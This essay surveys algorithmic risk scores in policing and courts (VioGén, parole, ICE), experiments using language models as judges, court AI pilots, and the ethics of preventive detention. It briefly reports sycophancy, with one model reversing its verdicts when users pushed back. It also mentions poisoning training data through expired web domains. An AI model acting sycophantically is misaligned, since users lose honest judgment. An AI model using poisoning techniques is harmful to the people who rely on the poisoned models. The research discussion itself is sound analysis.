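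In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the effect of such tools on pretrial and sentencing decisions "modest or nonexistent". That describes Virginia and Dane County better than Kentucky. One reason may be that Kentucky's legislature wanted far more lenient bail than judges were granting, so the advice often differed from what judges would have done without it and could change more of their decisions.

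### Spain's VioGén and the officers who accept its result

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to decide how much protection to give a woman who reports abuse by a partner or former partner. An officer asks her questions, and the software adds up the answers with fixed weights and assigns a risk level, from negligible to extreme, that determines what the police do for her. Officers can raise the level but keep the computed one in 95 percent of cases, according to the Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*.

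Officials gave the same figure in a New York Times investigation that Malaysia's The Star republished as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The investigation reported that since 2007 men had killed at least 247 women whose risk VioGén had assessed. A judicial review examined 98 of those killings, and in 55 of them the software had rated the woman's risk as negligible or low.

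That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many women get those ratings. Eticas puts 45 percent of all cases in the lowest category alone. If 80 percent of women were rated negligible or low (an invented figure), they would account for 56 percent of the deaths, but each would be about a third as likely to be killed as a woman with a higher rating. The police also protect women with higher ratings more closely, which may prevent some killings and make the ratings look less accurate than they are. For lesser violence, the two lowest categories seem to be in the right order, since about 8 percent of women rated negligible and 14 percent of those rated low reported being harmed again.

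Outsiders have had to work with partial data. In 2018 Eticas proposed a free, confidential internal audit, but the interior ministry did not approve it, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. Eticas instead interviewed survivors and used public records. In the text of its audit on the AI Incident Database, Eticas acknowledges that its sample does not represent victims in general. It also reports that officers raise the risk level even less often when they feel overworked, as one would expect if they treat the computed level as a default.

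A low score can also influence officials who never met the victim. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a mother who asked a judge to stop her children's father from seeing them. The judge refused, partly because the police had estimated the risk as low. Seven months later, in September 2018, the father killed both children.

AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) notes critics' claim that some officers "blindly rely" on the software. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The 95 percent figure is weaker evidence of this bias than it seems, because the officer fills in the answers that produce the score, so it already partly reflects his own view of the case. He may also agree with most of the results, as the Dane County judge did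 with recommendations he had not seen. A better test would be how often officers keep the computed level when a victim has told them something alarming that the questionnaire leaves out, but no one seems to have measured that.

Spain's government announced an overhaul of VioGén in January 2025, after questions about the system's effectiveness (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025). The new version, VioGén 2, drops the "no risk" category and requires officers to enter more detail about the victim (Spain in English, 2025). The interior ministry called the overhaul a scheduled update and credited the system with reducing repeat violence. Dropping the category and collecting more detail may improve the score, but neither change gives officers more time or reason to question it.

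### Parole and immigration officers

Parole officers in Georgia depart from recommendations more often. The state scores people leaving prison from 1 to 10 and recommends standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialized supervision for 9 or 10. *Striking a Balance*, a working paper by Assamidanov and Powell (2023), studies 8,352 people with scores next to a cut-off. Officers followed the recommendation for 6,157 of them, chose stricter supervision for 1,254 and lighter for 941.

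When officers supervised people more strictly than the score recommended, the rearrest rate over three years was 5 to 8 percentage points lower. Lighter supervision than recommended made no significant difference, so officers may have saved staff time without increasing rearrests. Assamidanov and Powell take this as evidence that officers notice things the score misses.

Their evidence is weaker than a trial would be. They say that the state assigned officers to parolees at random, but the officers still chose whom to supervise more strictly. The people they chose were older, had fewer past felony arrests and were less often in prison for property crime, all of which usually go with less rearrest. The researchers argue that the bias runs the other way because officers picked people with violent records, and they adjust for many such differences. Still, a man with a violent record may be less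 likely than a habitual thief to be arrested again for anything. (Powell also works for the agency that supervises the parolees.)

*Risk Assessment as Policy*, by David Hausman, reports that officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) virtually never overrode the software's advice to detain someone. Hausman had not seen this pattern among judges in any court, and he suggests that the officers may lack the independence to decide otherwise. Albright adds that, on Hausman's figures, release rates fell by half after the agency stopped the software from recommending release. The agency changed the predictions at the same time, so the fall can't be attributed to the recommendations alone. Even so, managers could apparently change the policy by adjusting the software, without announcing a new one.

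### What experiments with invented cases can show

Researchers also test how risk scores affect decisions by giving people written descriptions of invented defendants, with or without a score. Stevenson and Doleac cite one such experiment on practising judges, by Skeem and colleagues (2019). Risk information widened the gap between the judges' sentences for poorer and richer defendants, possibly because it triggered stereotypes about poor people. The descriptions were otherwise the same, so the experiment isolates the effect of the score, which is seldom possible with court records.

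Many such experiments use members of the public instead, who are much easier to recruit. Their answers can show whether a number informs or anchors someone who knows little about crime. But volunteers don't risk losing an election or have to face a victim's family, so the experiments reveal little about how blame affects decisions. Volunteers also lack a judge's memory of earlier cases, and an experiment that lasts an hour can't detect the kind of fading that took a year or two in Virginia.

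### Whether a human in the loop controls the outcome

Agencies often answer criticism of their software by saying that a "human in the loop" makes the final decision. This guarantees control only if that person rejects bad advice and follows good advice. How often people follow advice varies widely.

| Who decides | What the software advises | How often the decision matches |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish police using VioGén | Risk level for a victim | About 95% |
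| ICE officers | Detention | Almost always |
| Georgia parole officers, borderline cases | Level of supervision | 74% |
| Bail judges in the election study | Release | 88% |
| Bail judges in the election study | Detention | 33% |
| Virginia judges | Diversion from jail or prison | 44% |

The people who routinely accept scores are mainly officers who work for the agency that runs the software, while those who often reject them are mainly judges, who don't work for it. Georgia's parole officers are an exception, although the borderline cases in that study are the ones where an officer has most reason to disagree. Officers who accept nearly every score add little protection against a bad one, even if the decision is legally theirs.

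Frequent overrides do not prove human control either. In the mid-Atlantic city, 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. When Virginia's judges departed from the scores, their leniency towards young defendants followed an old principle of sentencing, but their different treatment of Black and white defendants with similar scores had no such justification.

The number of overrides therefore can't show whether a person is in control. A police force could learn more by having officers record their own rating before they see the software's result, in a random sample of cases. If the officers' ratings varied much more than their final decisions, the software would be replacing their judgment. If the two were nearly the same, the high rate of acceptance would be harmless, but the score might be adding little.

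## Letting the machine give the judgment

When a Spanish officer keeps the risk level VioGén computed, he accepts a forecast of what a violent man will do. Courts mostly do a different job, called adjudicating. Suppose a tenant sues for an $800 deposit that her landlord kept because of a broken window. The judge has to find the facts (who broke the window, and when), apply the law (the lease and the local rules on deposits) and give reasons the loser can read and challenge.

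A forecast comes true or it doesn't, at least when the court releases the defendant. No later event will show whether the landlord should have paid. Researchers therefore test machine judges indirectly. They choose cases in which the law gives a clear answer, or they change something that shouldn't matter, such as whose argument comes first, and see whether the winner changes. The machines in these tests are large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. (Llama 3, which researchers tried on Dane County's bail cases, is one.)

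### Precedent and sympathy

The best-known tests reuse cases that scholars had already put to real judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. They varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with a precedent (an earlier ruling on the same legal point) and how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which the law treats as irrelevant. Each judge saw one of the four resulting versions of the case.

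The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rates at which they upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned what the defendants were like. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) ran the same case with 91 elite law students and got the opposite result.

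Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It behaved like the students, responding strongly to precedent and not to sympathy. They then tried to make it act more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts but dismiss them as legally irrelevant. Another language model wrote that summary, and Posner and Saran lightly edited it.

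Newer models have been tested on a second case borrowed from a study of human judges. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a dispute over a road accident. A judge sitting in Wyoming or South Dakota had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law, using a fixed rule in one state and a more flexible standard in the other. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every version of the case, but some other models did not.

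| Who decided | Case | Effect of the law | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | War crimes appeal | None detected | Strong |
| 91 law students | War crimes appeal | Strong | Little or none |
| GPT-4o | War crimes appeal | Strong | None found |
| 61 federal judges | Road accident | Weak at best | None found |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | Road accident | Followed every time | None found |

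Posner takes these results as a warning about machines. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He thinks experienced judges depart from the letter of the law because they have learned when it leads to injustice. Spamann and Klöhn call the same behaviour bias, and a defendant whose appeal fails because he seems unpleasant would probably agree with them.

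The evidence for either reading is thin. About 16 judges saw each war crimes defendant, so the size of the sympathy effect is very uncertain, and the larger road accident study found no such effect. The precedent in the war crimes case was deliberately weak, so a judge could reasonably give it little weight, and a model that responds strongly to it may be relying on it too much. In the road accident case, Posner and Saran counted any departure from the law as an error, but a flexible standard leaves a judge some room to depart. The models' perfect record may also be partly due to memorization, since Klerman and Spamann published their study before GPT-5 was trained.

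### Hard cases and the order of the arguments

The road accident had an answer that the researchers could mark as right, but many appeals don't. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) collected 500 hard questions from real cases and put each one to the leading models of the time repeatedly, in identical words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes named different winners for the same question, even on the setting that makes their output most repeatable.

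Companies have since replaced those models, but the problem remains. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge dissented. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides. The twenty judges were other models or the same models on different settings. Each judge received the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and had to name the winner.

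Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random, so if the quality of the argument made no difference, each advocate would win half its cases. The better advocate won between 58 and 71 percent of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and more than 90 percent of the time. Some of this effect is appropriate, because a good argument ought to persuade. But the merits of the cases were the same whoever argued them, so a party who could afford the better advocate would have an advantage unrelated to being right. The study has no figure for human judges, who are surely also influenced by good lawyers.

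Suttle and Lillis then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. The table shows how often this changed the winner for four of the judges. They compare these changes with how often each model gave its usual answer when asked the same question repeatedly without any arguments, and conclude that for almost every model the order mattered substantially more than chance variation. The last column converts their consistency figures into the share of cases in which two identical runs would disagree. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92 percent of the time. Two runs would disagree in 15 percent of cases (2 × 0.92 × 0.08) if the other 8 percent were spread evenly over all the cases, and in 8 percent if it all came from a few toss-up cases.

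| Model acting as judge | Winner changed when the order was reversed | Change to expect from randomness alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 11% | 8–15% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 7–13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 18% | 3–6% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 28–40% |

Randomness alone could explain Gemini's 11 percent but not Claude's 18 percent, even allowing for a margin of error of about seven points. The margin is that wide because the percentages imply only about 116 pairs of trials per model. GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, did about as well as a coin toss. Whether page order or chance decided a case may not matter to the losing party, but it matters to a court, because a court could remove an order effect by running each case in both orders and sending the split decisions to a person.

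The stronger models had steady preferences in most of the 15 cases. In those, they sided with the party that had won in the real court only about half the time (36 to 55 percent, depending on the model and setting). Their disagreements with the court can't be counted as errors, because a human judge had agreed with the loser in every one of these cases. But a country that replaced its appeal judges with these models would get different law.

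In a further test, the models first decided a case from the facts alone and then read an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11 percent of trials when it saw the argument on its own, and in 55 percent when the argument came as the user's reply to its earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that comes from training models to be helpful. GPT-5.1 and Gemini showed little or no such effect. A judge who uses a chatbot to test her own reasoning should know whether it is sycophantic, because one that changes its answer whenever she disagrees can't help her find her mistakes.

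The order of evidence affects models' judgments in criminal cases too. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified cases previously used with human participants. Both models rated the defendant as more likely to be guilty when the incriminating evidence came last, as people do. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2, and careful instructions did not reliably remove it. Bessis and colleagues point out that presenting the same evidence in a different order should make no difference, because the probability of guilt is the same whichever item one considers first.

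### Asking a model what a word means

Judges have also started to ask models narrower questions. A federal appellate judge asked one whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He disclosed this in his opinion and found the answer helpful, though the outcome did not depend on it. Supporters think models could make such rulings more objective, because they learn from enormous amounts of ordinary writing and so offer a kind of evidence about how people use words. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, call this a false promise.

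The main practical objection is that a model's answer depends on how the judge words the question. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions reworded without changing their meaning. Rewording changed the answer from right to wrong or the reverse on up to 23 percent of the questions, and up to 47 percent of the sets of rewordings produced conflicting answers. None of these were legal questions, but legal questions have less definite answers, so models would probably be no more consistent on them. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) adds that judges should hesitate to rely on even a stable model if it is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of its confidence. A judge who wants a particular answer can also keep rewording the question until she gets it, then quote only the last attempt in her opinion.

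### What courts delegate today

The most familiar machine judgment is the speeding fine. A camera measures the car's speed, software reads the plate, and the owner gets a penalty in the post. The outcome is fully delegated, and people complain about revenue far more often than about justice. The facts come down to one measurement, the legal limit is a number, and a schedule fixes the penalty in advance. A driver who disputes the fine can usually go to court. Kentucky's automatic release of people arrested for low-level offences also ran without a judge and was just as simple.

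Nothing comparable exists for contested cases in ordinary courts. In 2019 news outlets around the world reported that Estonia was building a "robot judge" for small claims, but the country's justice ministry later denied it. China's "smart courts" use software to find similar past cases and help draft documents. In guidance from December 2022, the Supreme People's Court said that AI may assist judges but may not decide in their place, so on paper China's courts delegate no more than a recommendation.

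American courts are now testing the same level of delegation. In February 2026 about half a dozen civil judges in Los Angeles County got access to Learned Hand, a tool that summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings using samples of the judge's own writing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026). The judges must review and edit each draft. The company behind the tool says courts in ten states use it. Michigan's Supreme Court has used it since the summer of 2025 to review requests for permission to appeal, including in criminal cases.

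Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles district attorney, accepts AI for repetitive tasks but objects to its draft rulings. He says even a human clerk's tentative ruling greatly influences a judge who has not yet taken a position. The evidence on anchoring supports him, since judges' sentences moved with recommendations that contained plain arithmetic errors. A court could reduce the effect by having the judge note her own view before opening the draft, although that uses up some of the time the tool is meant to save.

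The pilot may expand beyond civil cases. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that the county's contract, worth about $314,000, includes a plan to test the tool in criminal, family and probate divisions. Officials would not explain in detail how they will decide whether that is safe. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias but had not published any results. One Los Angeles judge, speaking anonymously, was alarmed to hear colleagues suggest that the tool might one day assess claims that racial bias had tainted a conviction.

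Judges elsewhere use general-purpose chatbots without a pilot program. According to Avery (2026) in the *NYU Law Review Online*, the practice began to attract wide attention in September 2023, when Lord Justice Birss of the Court of Appeal in London spoke publicly about using generative AI to help draft a judgment. In a 2026 survey described in Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*, about a third of the federal judges who replied permitted or encouraged AI in their chambers, 20 percent prohibited it and nearly 18 percent discouraged it. According to the study, AI was not yet a routine part of how most judges decide cases.

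The risk in this informal use is that nobody checks the output. In 2025 two federal judges, in Mississippi and New Jersey, withdrew orders with serious errors after their staff had used generative AI, and the Senate looked into both. Lawyers make the same mistake far more often. CalMatters reports that Damien Charlotin, a researcher who tracks such cases, has documented hundreds in which litigants, lawyers or judges made errors with AI, nearly 90 of them in California. Many involve citations to cases that don't exist. Fake citations are easy to find by looking them up, but noticing that a draft misdescribes a real case takes careful reading, which a judge with a backlog is unlikely to have time for.

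### A hearing before a machine

Courts need people to accept their rulings, including those who lose. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), the legal scholars Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia ran two experiments on whether the public would see a machine's judgment as fair. People thought proceedings before a human judge were fairer. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing, and when its decision was easier to interpret. In some versions, people saw proceedings before the AI judge as no less fair than those before a human.

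The reasons people gave are more surprising than the gap, because they worried more about whether the machine would be accurate and thorough than about whether it could understand the litigant or give the litigant a chance to speak. If those are their real reasons, much of the resistance to machine judges comes from doubts about how well they work, and it may fade as people get used to them. But these were imagined cases, and someone who has just lost custody of a child because of a computer's ruling may feel differently.

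People's sense of fairness can also mislead them. Suttle and Lillis argue that the right to a hearing matters only if the decision-maker can be persuaded by what the parties say, without simply siding with the better speaker. A hearing before GPT-5 nano would fail that test, because swapping the order of the arguments changed its decision more often than not. The parties would have no way to tell, since each would have had their say and received a fluent ruling.

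Written reasons are an imperfect record of motive, whether they come from a model or a judge. Posner doubts that the reasons a model gives are what led it to its decision. Suttle and Lillis occasionally found a model naming one party as the winner after reasoning that pointed to the other. But the federal judges in the war crimes experiment wrote pages about precedent and nothing about the defendant's character, which seemed to be what influenced them. Written reasons are still useful, because an appeal court can check whether they support the result, whatever produced it.

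Some supporters of AI judges would therefore ignore motives and ask only whether a machine's opinions persuade expert readers as well as a human judge's do. This test is harder to pass than it may seem. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes how models of that period, including GPT-4.1, performed on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The best answers could look professionally drafted to a non-expert, but the examiners put the models' factual correctness at 72 percent on average and the accuracy of their legal reasoning below 40 percent. Newer models would probably score higher, but most litigants lack the expertise the examiners needed to see the problem.

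### The case for machines in small claims

The argument for machine judges is strongest where the alternative is often no judge at all. Suppose the tenant has a 70 percent chance of winning back her $800, and that going to court would cost her $500 in fees and lost wages. On average she would win $560 and spend $500, so she may well not bother. If a machine could decide the claim for $50, she would come out $430 ahead on average, even if it were a worse judge that gave her only a 60 percent chance. Comparing the machine only with a careful judge misses this benefit to people who would otherwise not go to court.

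Cheap judgments also attract weak claims. A tenant with a 10 percent chance would lose $420 on average in the human court and gain $30 in the machine's. Landlords would have to answer many more claims like hers, perhaps with a chatbot of their own. Shlomo Klapper, who founded Learned Hand, already blames public access to chatbots for a rise in people suing without a lawyer, and offers his product as the remedy. (He has an obvious interest in saying so.)

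Machines may also be more consistent than judges, at least on easy questions. Posner reports that human judges gave inconsistent answers in the road accident case and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong. But consistency can do more harm when the answer is wrong. If 1,000 tenants have leases with the same confusing clause, and five of 50 judges misread it, about 100 tenants lose unfairly, and an appeal court can see from the conflicting rulings that the clause's meaning needs settling. If one model decides every case and misreads the clause, all 1,000 lose, and there are no conflicting rulings to reveal the mistake. Once somebody notices, though, a single correction fixes every later case.

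A single model that judges everyone is also easier to exploit. A company with thousands of similar disputes could test its arguments on the model until it found the wording that won most often. Someone could also tamper with the model's training data. At a panel described in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?*, one speaker cited work by Google researchers suggesting that $60 spent on expired web domains could plant a false fact in a model's training data. The panelists agreed that judges should not hand their decisions to a model.

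The experiments did not test whether a model can establish the facts, which is the hardest part of many small claims. The models received the facts in writing, and in the appeals those facts were already settled. The tenant's case depends on whether she or the landlord is telling the truth about the window, and no result described here shows that a model can judge that from two accounts and a blurry photograph. Parking fines, late fees and delayed flights are better candidates for machine judgment because a record settles the facts.

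Private arbitration will probably adopt machine judgments first. Parties can agree by contract to let someone other than a court settle their dispute, and the American Arbitration Association has developed an AI platform for arbitration. Such platforms could make decisions much faster and cheaper. But customers who scrolled past the contract's terms may have consented only nominally, and a company that picks the forum for all its disputes has a reason to prefer one that suits it.

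Courts do more than settle disputes, so better software wouldn't remove every objection to machine judgment. In common-law countries, a ruling on a new question becomes law for later cases. According to Jotwell, Re and Solow-Niederman distinguish "equitable" justice, in which a judge uses discretion in an individual case, from "codified" justice, which applies a standard procedure to the facts. A speeding fine is codified justice, and few people object to the lack of discretion. A model that learned from past opinions and decided every appeal would apply existing law more consistently than judges do, but someone would still have to decide when to change the law. If a software update changed it, the company that wrote the update would be making law.

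A human judge also has to answer for the result. Posner, who expects judges to use AI increasingly behind the scenes, says of close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." But judicial immunity protects judges from lawsuits over their rulings, and in August 2026 a court held that it covers a judge accused of relying wholly on AI for an order, as Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial Immunity* (2026) reports. The loser's remedy is normally an appeal, but litigants in Los Angeles won't know whether the software has looked at their case, CalMatters notes. That makes it hard for them to appeal on the ground that it was used.

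## The case for and against acting on a predicted crime

A predicted crime hasn't happened, and if officials act on the prediction it may never happen, so an appeal court can't check the prediction the way it can check a judge's finding about who broke a tenant's window. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about what the state may do on the basis of such a prediction, and their arguments are easier to compare when applied to one person.

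Suppose a man has served a sentence for assault and gone home, and faces no new charge. Before his release, staff scored him with the Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool (OxRec), which estimates how likely someone leaving prison is to commit a violent offence. He is in the medium-risk group, in which 30 percent of people committed one within two years, according to Slobogin's *Principles of Risk Assessment*. The state could leave him alone, offer him support, send an officer to his door, put him under surveillance or lock him up.

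### Punishment before the act

Andrew von Hirsch, a theorist of punishment whom Slobogin quotes, argued in 1985 that punishment condemns a person for a wrongful choice. On this view, nobody may punish a person for a crime that a score predicts, because he has not chosen to commit it. A better forecast would not change this, even if it raised the probability from 30 percent to 99.

One reply is to let the past act set the limits of the punishment and use the forecast only within them. Slobogin (2021) proposes sentence ranges based on what the offender deserves, within which expert parole boards choose the length partly by risk. If the range for the man's assault was two to five years, a board could have kept him for the full five because of his score. Von Hirsch could answer that the man would have served three of those years for a prediction. The state would also have no further power over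 him under this proposal once he had served the longest sentence he deserves.

Defenders of preventive detention argue that it need not be punishment, just as a health officer can quarantine a traveller without blaming him for being infectious.

### *Salerno* and the presumption of innocence

The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned in much the same way in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). The Bail Reform Act of 1984 let federal courts jail defendants before trial if no conditions of release would keep the public safe. Prosecutors used it against Anthony Salerno, whom they described as the boss of the Genovese crime family, and Vincent Cafaro, one of its captains. The Court upheld the Act by six votes to three. It held that Congress meant to prevent danger, not to punish, and that the detention was not excessive for that purpose. It also noted that governments already detained some dangerous people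 without convicting them, including people with serious mental illness and enemy aliens in wartime.

The majority relied heavily on the Act's limits. The Act covered only serious charges and gave the defendant a hearing, a lawyer and an immediate appeal. Prosecutors had to prove the danger by "clear and convincing evidence", and the judge had to give written reasons. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that "liberty is the norm" and that detention without trial is the "carefully limited exception".

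Justice Thurgood Marshall, in dissent, thought that the word "regulation" could excuse almost anything. Congress might find that unemployed people commit much of the violent crime and that much of it happens at night. A dusk-to-dawn curfew for the unemployed would then count as regulation too. His main argument concerned the presumption of innocence:

1. If a jury acquits a defendant, the state can't go on holding him because he is dangerous.
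2. A defendant is as innocent on the day before his trial as on the morning after his acquittal.
3. So the state can't hold him before his trial because he is dangerous.

Marshall did accept detention to stop a defendant from fleeing or intimidating witnesses, since that protects the trial itself.

The majority's defenders can argue that requiring a charge limits the state's power, even if the charge proves nothing about the future. Without that limit, officials could detain anyone they thought dangerous. But Justice John Paul Stevens, who also dissented, wrote that if the evidence of imminent danger is strong enough for an emergency detention, it is strong enough whether or not a grand jury has indicted the person. He left open the possibility that the government could briefly detain someone who was virtually certain to kill a group of people.

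The man with the 30 percent score faces no charge, so *Salerno* doesn't authorise detaining him. Stevens's exception doesn't cover him either. If his risk is spread evenly over the two years, his chance of committing his first violent offence on any given day is about one in 2,000.

Cafaro's case is a reason to be wary of official forecasts, even those tested at a hearing. Before the Court heard the case, he had become an informant, and the government had agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. Marshall remarked that the danger Cafaro posed had apparently vanished.

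### The freedom to prove a forecast wrong

Susser (2021) argues in *Predictive Policing and the Ethics of Preemption* that people's ability to surprise those who make predictions about them is a mark of being a moral subject. In his view, police who act against a flagged person either treat that person as a machine, if they are sure what the person will do, or use the person for other people's benefit, if they are not. The philosopher Saul Smilansky makes the related argument that punishing people before they commit a crime closes the "window of moral opportunity" in which they could still choose to do right.

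The first half of the dilemma is a weak objection to a score reported as a probability. A score of 30 percent implies that 70 of every 100 men who receive it will stay out of trouble, so nobody who understands it would regard the man's future as settled. The objection is stronger when an officer remembers only the label "high risk" and not the number. The second half is harder to answer. States do burden harmless people for the safety of others, for example by searching every airline passenger, but passengers share that burden equally and it lasts a minute, whereas the man would bear his alone, perhaps for years.

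Susser adds that a score based on someone's history ties him to a past he cannot change. Slobogin would meet part of this objection by basing scores as far as possible on things a person can change, such as drug use. OxRec does this only partly. It counts drug and alcohol problems, but also a previous prison sentence and never having married.

### The gatecrasher

A puzzle published by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen in 1977 explains why many people distrust statistical evidence. The organizers of a rodeo count 1,000 people in the seats, but only 499 have paid. They issued no tickets and have no witnesses, and they sue one spectator for the price of admission. The chance that he didn't pay is 50.1 percent, and civil courts usually decide for whichever side is more likely to be right. Yet few people think he should lose, because the figure describes the crowd and includes no evidence about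 him in particular. If a court accepted it, the organizers could sue all 1,000 spectators, win every case, and collect a second payment from the 499 who had already paid.

The man's score is also based on what other people did. An official who relies on it alone treats him as the rodeo's organizers treated the spectator, but on weaker statistical evidence.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whose work Susser discusses, replies that all judgment relies on generalization. A court believes an eyewitness who stood ten feet away in daylight because witnesses in that position are usually right. And although the rodeo could have issued tickets, no one could have direct evidence of an act that hasn't happened. Both points are sound, but the second doesn't rule out evidence about the man himself, such as a threat he has made or a weapon he has bought, which is quite different from the fact that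 30 of 100 men with his record offended.

The inputs to the score matter too. A past conviction at least records something the person did, but OxRec also uses the deprivation of the person's neighbourhood, measured partly by the neighbours' incomes and divorces. Slobogin accepts that such factors can insult a person's dignity, and would allow them only if they make the score appreciably more accurate.

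### How targeting could increase crime

Bernard Harcourt argues in *Against Prediction* (2007) that watching one group more closely can increase total crime, an objection that doesn't depend on rights. Police have limited time, so they watch everyone else less. If the targeted group responds much less than everyone else to the chance of getting caught, the extra attention prevents fewer crimes in that group than the reduced attention allows elsewhere.

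Suppose a town has 10,000 people. Each year, 100 of the 1,000 people with high scores commit an offence, as do 450 of the other 9,000. The police search 1,000 people, one in ten from each group, and catch 55 offenders. Then they move 100 searches from the other group to the high-scoring group.

| | Searches before | Searches after | Offenders before | Offenders after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores (1,000 people) | 100 | 200 | 100 | 90 |
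| Everyone else (9,000 people) | 900 | 800 | 450 | 475 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 550 | 565 |

The searches deter only ten people in the high-scoring group, perhaps because its members have few other ways to earn money. The rest of the town reacts more strongly, and 25 more people offend, so the town now has 15 more offenders. Yet the police catch about 60 instead of 55, so their own statistics show an improvement. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing the book, likewise notes that searches can become much more successful while total crime rises.

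This result depends on invented figures for how people react to searches. If the extra searches had deterred more than 25 people in the high-scoring group, total crime would have fallen. Because members of that group offend at twice the rate of everyone else in this town, the policy increases total crime only if they are less than half as responsive to searches.

Nobody seems to know how different groups respond to policing. Harcourt (2011), in the blog post *Minority Report*, admits that "we have no idea" how groups compare, though he thinks it a reasonable guess that a group with more offenders responds less. Peter Moskos, another reviewer, finds the argument more intriguing as theory than as practice. *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2018) argues that profiling is always efficient if the authorities implement it properly. A department that knew how each group responded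 could send officers where they deter the most crime. But a risk score measures how likely someone is to offend, not how that person would respond to a patrol.

Harcourt has a second argument for readers who doubt that people weigh the odds of getting caught. Targeting one group gives its members more criminal records than their share of offences would justify, and those records damage their jobs, schooling and families, which leads to more crime. The evidence on prison fits this argument better than it fits the first. Open Philanthropy's *The Impacts of Incarceration on Crime* (2017) found that tougher sentences hardly deter crime and that prison tends to increase offending after release, although it called its overall estimate uncertain. (The chance of getting caught may deter people more than the length of a sentence does, so this doesn't refute the first argument.)

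### From answering crime to pre-empting it

The Oxford law professor Lucia Zedner worries more about the direction of the law than about any one forecast. In *Pre-crime and post-criminology?* she describes a shift in which the state, instead of responding to crime as a wrong after it happens, tries to prevent it as a risk. She admits that the contrast oversimplifies. In the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Pre-crime and pre-punishment*, she warns that the word "pre-crime" makes early action seem normal because it labels as criminal something that hasn't occurred.

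Her examples are British laws that need no risk score. Under the Terrorism Act 2006, someone who buys a map or railway timetable intending to commit terrorism can get a life sentence. Anti-social behaviour orders restricted people's liberty to prevent harms that the orders might define only loosely. Each measure may seem reasonable when Parliament passes it, but together they let the state act earlier and earlier.

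The terrorism offence requires proof of what the defendant intended and of something he did, and a risk score never provides either. Zedner also wants courts to require proof beyond reasonable doubt, even for attempts, that the person would have gone on to commit the crime. That standard is very strict, since police who seize a gunman at the door of a bank could hardly prove that he would have fired. Her more general conclusion, that prevention "makes good sense" but coercive measures need firm limits, is easier to accept.

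### The forecasts judges already make

The simplest argument for scores is that a judge setting bail has to make a forecast anyway, so she should use software if it forecasts more accurately and consistently. Slobogin takes this view of sentencing. The results from the mid-Atlantic city support this argument, but those from Dane County do not.

The argument that software can improve on human forecasts doesn't justify scoring people who face no decision, whatever its merits in court. A judge must decide whether to release or hold a defendant, which requires a forecast. Nobody has to make one about a man who has finished his sentence, so the software has no human forecast to improve on.

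Slobogin defends only some uses of scores. He thinks existing tools rarely meet the standards a legal system should demand, and he proposes three principles. Under the fit principle, a tool must predict what the law cares about, which for prison means serious violence over a short period. But the research behind one widely used tool counted simple assaults and looked seven years ahead. The validity principle requires testing on people like the one being scored, and an AUC of about 0.75 for any decision about confinement. The fairness principle excludes race and favours risk factors that people can change.

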